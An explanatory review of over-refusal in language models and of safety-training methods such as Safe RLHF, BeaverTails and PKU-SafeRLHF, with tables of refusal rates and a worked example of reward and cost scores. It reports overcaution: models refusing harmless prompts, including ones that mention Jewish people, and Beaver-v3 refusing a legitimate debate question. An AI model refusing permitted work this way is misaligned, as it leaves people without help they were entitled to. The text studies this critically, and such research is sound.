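Over-refusal remains common in some models from other developers. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, most of them released between 2023 and early 2025. They did not test Claude or GPT models. The table gives some of their results on OR-Bench, a benchmark whose harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones.

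| Model | Refused harmless prompts | Gave unsafe replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two kinds of error was close to zero (−0.03). Qwen rarely made either error, while Airavata often made both. A model can therefore be safe without often refusing harmless prompts. A trade-off could still exist within a single model, because the correlation is across models with different abilities and training.

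Two language models judged the replies. Their measurements of over-refusal agreed closely, but they often disagreed about which replies were harmful, so the over-refusal figures are more reliable than the harm figures. The judges also put canned and explained refusals in the same category, so the audit doesn't measure whether models have become better at explaining their refusals.

Some refusals still seem to depend on identity terms, as Chehbouni and colleagues found earlier in models trained on HH-RLHF. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. When a user wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B replied that it could not provide a response that might seem discriminatory.

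## Does labelling every reply for both helpfulness and harmlessness remove the tension?

Constitutional AI replaced the people who judged harm with a language model. Researchers at Peking University kept human judges but had them rank the same replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. This is called a dual preference. In HH-RLHF, each pair of replies has only one label, because the judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness came from different conversations.

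If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness. A preference model trained on HH-RLHF has to infer from the conversation which standard applies. When annotators label every reply for both, two separate models can each learn one standard.

### Two rankings of the same replies

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took many of its questions from the red-teaming conversations that Ganguli and colleagues collected at Anthropic. It kept only the opening question of each conversation, so the data contains no later turns in which the assistant has already begun to help with a crime. Alpaca-7B, a small open model trained to follow instructions, wrote several replies to each question.

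Workers then labelled the replies in two stages. In the first, they checked each question and reply together against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. A reply counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category, but a harmful question could still receive a safe reply. In the second, workers saw several replies to one question, with their safety labels, and ranked them for helpfulness and for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe reply had to be above every unsafe one.

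The researchers began with a single stage and rejected every batch from the first two weeks, largely because they and the workers disagreed about what a harmless answer to a harmful question looks like. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15% after the researchers split the task.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) expanded the list to 19 categories and added three levels of severity. Individuals can deal with minor harm themselves, moderate harm needs professionals or the government to step in, and severe harm affects whole groups and needs a national or international response. Language models wrote about 78% of the questions. GPT-4 also suggested safety labels, which the human workers considered when making their own judgements.

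| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 16,851 | 44,600 |
| Question-answer pairs | 99,734, with 333,963 safety labels | 265,000 |
| Harm categories | 14 | 19 |
| Severity levels | none | 3 |
| Comparisons between replies | 361,903 | 166,800 |

PKU-SafeRLHF also contains single preferences, for which workers weighed helpfulness against harmlessness themselves and made one overall choice. Researchers can compare these with the separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels on the same replies.

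### A reward model and a cost model

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used the two rankings to train two models. The reward model, R, learns from the helpfulness rankings and gives more helpful replies higher scores. The cost model, C, learns from the harmlessness rankings and gives more harmful replies higher scores.

Rankings alone determine only the differences between scores, so a limit such as "cost at most zero" would be arbitrary. The safety labels give zero a meaning. Dai and colleagues imagined a reply exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, assigned it a cost of zero, and trained the model to fit

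P(reply is unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−C))

A reply counts as unsafe if its cost is positive and safe if its cost is negative. A cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that a worker would label the reply unsafe, and a cost of −2 to a 12% chance. The sign matched the workers' labels on about 96% of test replies in the first round of training and about 85% in the next two.

Ideally, the assistant would maximise R while keeping C at or below zero for every reply. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every reply a model might write, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead:

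maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ b

Here E means the average over questions and replies, and b is the limit. The Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimising under a constraint, combines the two parts into one expression:

E[R] − λ(E[C] − b), with λ ≥ 0

Training adjusts the assistant to make this expression larger and adjusts λ to make it smaller. If the average cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive, so λ grows and harm is penalised more heavily. If the average cost is below the limit, λ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more. At any given moment, λb does not depend on what the assistant writes, so the assistant is in effect trained to maximise R − λC.

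After each step, the researchers updated λ by the rule

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost − b)

The step size α was 0.04 in the second and third rounds. If λ is 1 and the average cost is two points above the limit, λ rises by about 8%.

### Three replies to a harmful request

Some invented scores show what this does to evasive answers. The last three columns give R − λC for three values of λ.

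| Reply | R | C | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 3 | 4 | 2.2 | 0.2 | −5 |
| Explained refusal | 1 | −1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Canned refusal | −1 | −3 | −0.4 | 1.1 | 5 |

The explained refusal beats compliance when 1 + λ is greater than 3 − 4λ, so λ must be above 0.4. It beats the canned refusal when 1 + λ is greater than −1 + 3λ, so λ must also be below 1. If λ is above 1, the canned refusal wins again, even though helpfulness and harmlessness are scored separately.

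The limit on average cost determines where λ settles. With a limit of −1, the assistant does best by always giving the explained refusal. With a limit of −2, it does best by giving the canned refusal half the time, and with a limit of −3, it must give the canned refusal every time. A limit of zero is too loose, because the assistant can comply with one harmful request in five and offset the cost with explained refusals. A limit of zero on each reply would rule out compliance, and the assistant would then do best by always giving the explained refusal, the more helpful of the two safe replies.

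In the example, the canned refusal has the lowest cost because an explanation can contain something harmful. When Dai and colleagues asked their first-round model about the ideal murder weapon, its reply began with a refusal but went on to discuss concealed knives and semi-automatic guns.

However, Ji and colleagues asked for the opposite ranking in their BeaverTails guide for workers. They called a flat refusal a "non-stick pan" and accepted it as safe, but told workers that a reply with more advice, facts or legal grounds was safer still. If the two refusals in the example swap costs, the explained refusal beats the canned one at every value of λ. Whether a strict limit brings back canned refusals therefore depends on how workers rank two safe refusals. The HH-RLHF red-teamers had no comparable instruction.

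### What happened when researchers tried it

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, the current model wrote replies, workers labelled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before training the model itself. From the second round, they also red-teamed the model to find questions it still handled badly.

On the test questions, workers judged 53% of Alpaca-7B's replies harmful, compared with 2.5% of Beaver-v3's. In head-to-head comparisons, people put Beaver-v3 ahead of Alpaca-7B by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which means they would prefer it about 89% and 80% of the time. When GPT-4 was the judge, the leads were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

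The researchers also scored replies with a reward model and a cost model trained on data from all three rounds. By these scores, about half of Alpaca-7B's replies were safe. The first two rounds mainly reduced harm, and the third mainly raised helpfulness. One would expect this pattern if λ falls once a model is safe enough, although the researchers also changed the questions, the data and the cost limit between rounds.

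They then compared Safe RLHF with training on R − νC, using seven fixed values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. The advantage may come from changing the weight, λ, during training. It may also come partly from settling on a better value than any of the seven, since Safe RLHF also uses a fixed weight once λ stops changing.

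The BeaverTails researchers made a more direct comparison with HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared several trained models with the original Alpaca-7B:

| Training | Preferred for helpfulness | Preferred for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF on dual preferences | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Fixed weighting on single preferences | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| Fixed weighting on HH-RLHF | 64.9% | 66.2% |

Ji and colleagues noticed that models trained on HH-RLHF often declined to respond or gave too little detail. They did not count these replies, but the observation fits what Anthropic saw in its own assistants. The comparison changes both the labels and the training method, so it cannot show how much the dual preferences contributed.

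The PKU-SafeRLHF experiments suggest that the quality of the questions, replies and labels matters at least as much as ranking replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness (dual preferences). Ji and colleagues trained three Alpaca models separately on PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, and measured how often judges preferred the trained model to the original. With PKU-SafeRLHF, dual preferences gave win rates 3 to 6 points higher than single preferences for helpfulness, and 0.4 to 6 points higher for harmlessness. But PKU-SafeRLHF's single preferences also gave higher win rates than BeaverTails' dual preferences, by 5 to 8 points for helpfulness and 2 to 25 points for harmlessness.

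### Nobody measured over-refusal

Dai and colleagues did not report how often their models refused harmless questions, and neither did the teams that built the two datasets. Their test questions focused on safety, so a model could have done well on them while refusing many harmless questions that sound dangerous.

The helpfulness reward R should discourage refusals of harmless questions, since they score low on R and usually do little to reduce the harm cost C. Some of the printed replies are still concerning. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 listed several, which the researchers counted as a successful attack. Beaver-v3 refused, saying the idea "goes against every principle of equitable and quality education". A student preparing for a debate might reasonably ask that question, but the training had taught the model not to answer it.

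Beaver-v3 also referred the user who asked about murder weapons to mental health professionals and a crisis centre. Its refusals in the printed examples give reasons, so they are not evasive in the way HH-RLHF models often were. But the referral resembles the therapy advice that Anthropic's early assistants gave too freely.

### Safe replies can offset unsafe ones

The limit on average cost has a serious weakness, because an extremely cautious refusal to one person can offset a harmful answer to another. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) called this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one reply has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero although half its replies are unsafe.

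Their remedy is to penalise only positive costs, replacing C with max(C, 0), so making an already safe reply more evasive does not lower its penalty. In the three-reply example, both refusals then have a penalty of zero. The explained refusal scores higher than the canned one for any λ, and higher than compliance when λ is above 0.5.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two models:

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
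|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Rectified | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The third row shows the problem, with an average cost far below zero but nearly a quarter of the replies unsafe. Peng and colleagues used the same cost model in training and testing, which may favour the rectified method, but the improvement was also large in the GPT-4 evaluation. Average helpfulness rose slightly under the rectified method and fell under Safe RLHF. Peng and colleagues did not count canned refusals, so the predicted effect on evasiveness remains untested.

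A model can also appear to meet the limit when it does not, because its average harmfulness score on a sample may be lower than its true average. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* by training with a stricter limit, then testing the model on questions held back from training. If a statistical upper bound on the average score exceeded the limit, the procedure returned no model.

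In 30 trials with a small model, the procedure never returned a version that exceeded the limit. But the guarantee covers only the average cost, so safe replies can still offset unsafe ones. Chittepu and colleagues also trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the safety labels that make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe replies, so a guarantee that the average is below zero is hard to interpret.

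### Choosing λ and trusting the cost model

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) objected that λ is hard to tune and that the best value may differ between questions. Safe RLHF adjusts λ automatically, but researchers must still choose its starting value, its step size and the cost limit. Dai and colleagues used a limit of 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. The three-reply example shows how much the choice of limit can matter, although its invented costs are on a different scale from theirs.

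Pandit and colleagues kept λ fixed and applied the penalty only when the average cost exceeded the limit. They proved that the average exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least the maximum reward divided by ε. In practice they used a moderate λ, which weakens the guarantee. Their limit also applies to the average, and they argued that enforcing a limit on every reply would make training brittle.

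Their criticism of the cost model is more relevant to evasive answers. When workers rank two safe replies, training raises the cost of the lower-ranked one, possibly above zero, where replies count as unsafe. Five replies to one question give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Pandit and colleagues also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words, so it penalises an assistant for explaining its refusal. For example, it gave a score of 0.70 to a reply that refused to help someone obtain sensitive government information and called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

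They replaced it with a classifier trained only to label replies safe or unsafe. Such a classifier should score a canned refusal and an explained one about the same, since both are safe. Dai and colleagues had found that using a safety classifier's output as the cost reduced harm much less than using their cost model. The two teams trained their classifiers on different data, so the results do not settle which approach is better.

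Direct preference optimisation has the same balancing problem. Peng and colleagues tested SACPO, which uses it to train for safety and helpfulness one after the other and has a setting that controls the balance between them. Starting from Llama3.2-3B, SACPO raised average helpfulness more than either Safe RLHF or the rectified method, but the cost model classified only 54% of its replies as safe. Starting from Alpaca-7B, the figure was 81%.

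### Can people judge helpfulness apart from harm?

All these methods assume that workers can judge how helpful a reply is while ignoring the harm it might do, which is an unnatural task. Under the BeaverTails guide, law and morality were not important when ranking helpfulness, and a more detailed crime plan counted as more helpful. Dai and colleagues learned in early discussions with the labelling team that workers might find this separation hard to understand, so they wrote guides with examples.

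Workers seemed to find it easier to agree when they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In Dai and colleagues' data, they agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared with 62% when they made one overall choice. The difference is modest, and in the larger BeaverTails dataset agreement was only 62% on helpfulness and 61% on harmlessness.

Agreement also doesn't show that workers kept the two standards apart, because they could all mark down harmful replies in the helpfulness ranking. In one example from PKU-SafeRLHF, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One reply explains how to use an intermediary, and the other warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. The warning ranks higher for both helpfulness and harmlessness, although the first reply does much more of what the user asked. But across the BeaverTails test data,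 helpfulness scores had no significant correlation with the safety labels, which suggests that workers didn't generally mix the two standards.

Some mixing of the two criteria may even be useful. If workers rate harmful replies as less helpful, the model gets less reward for complying with harmful requests, and a smaller λ is enough to prevent compliance. The instruction to rank informative refusals as safer also brings a kind of helpfulness into the harmlessness ranking. Workers who judged only risk might well prefer the canned refusal, because it contains nothing anyone could misuse.
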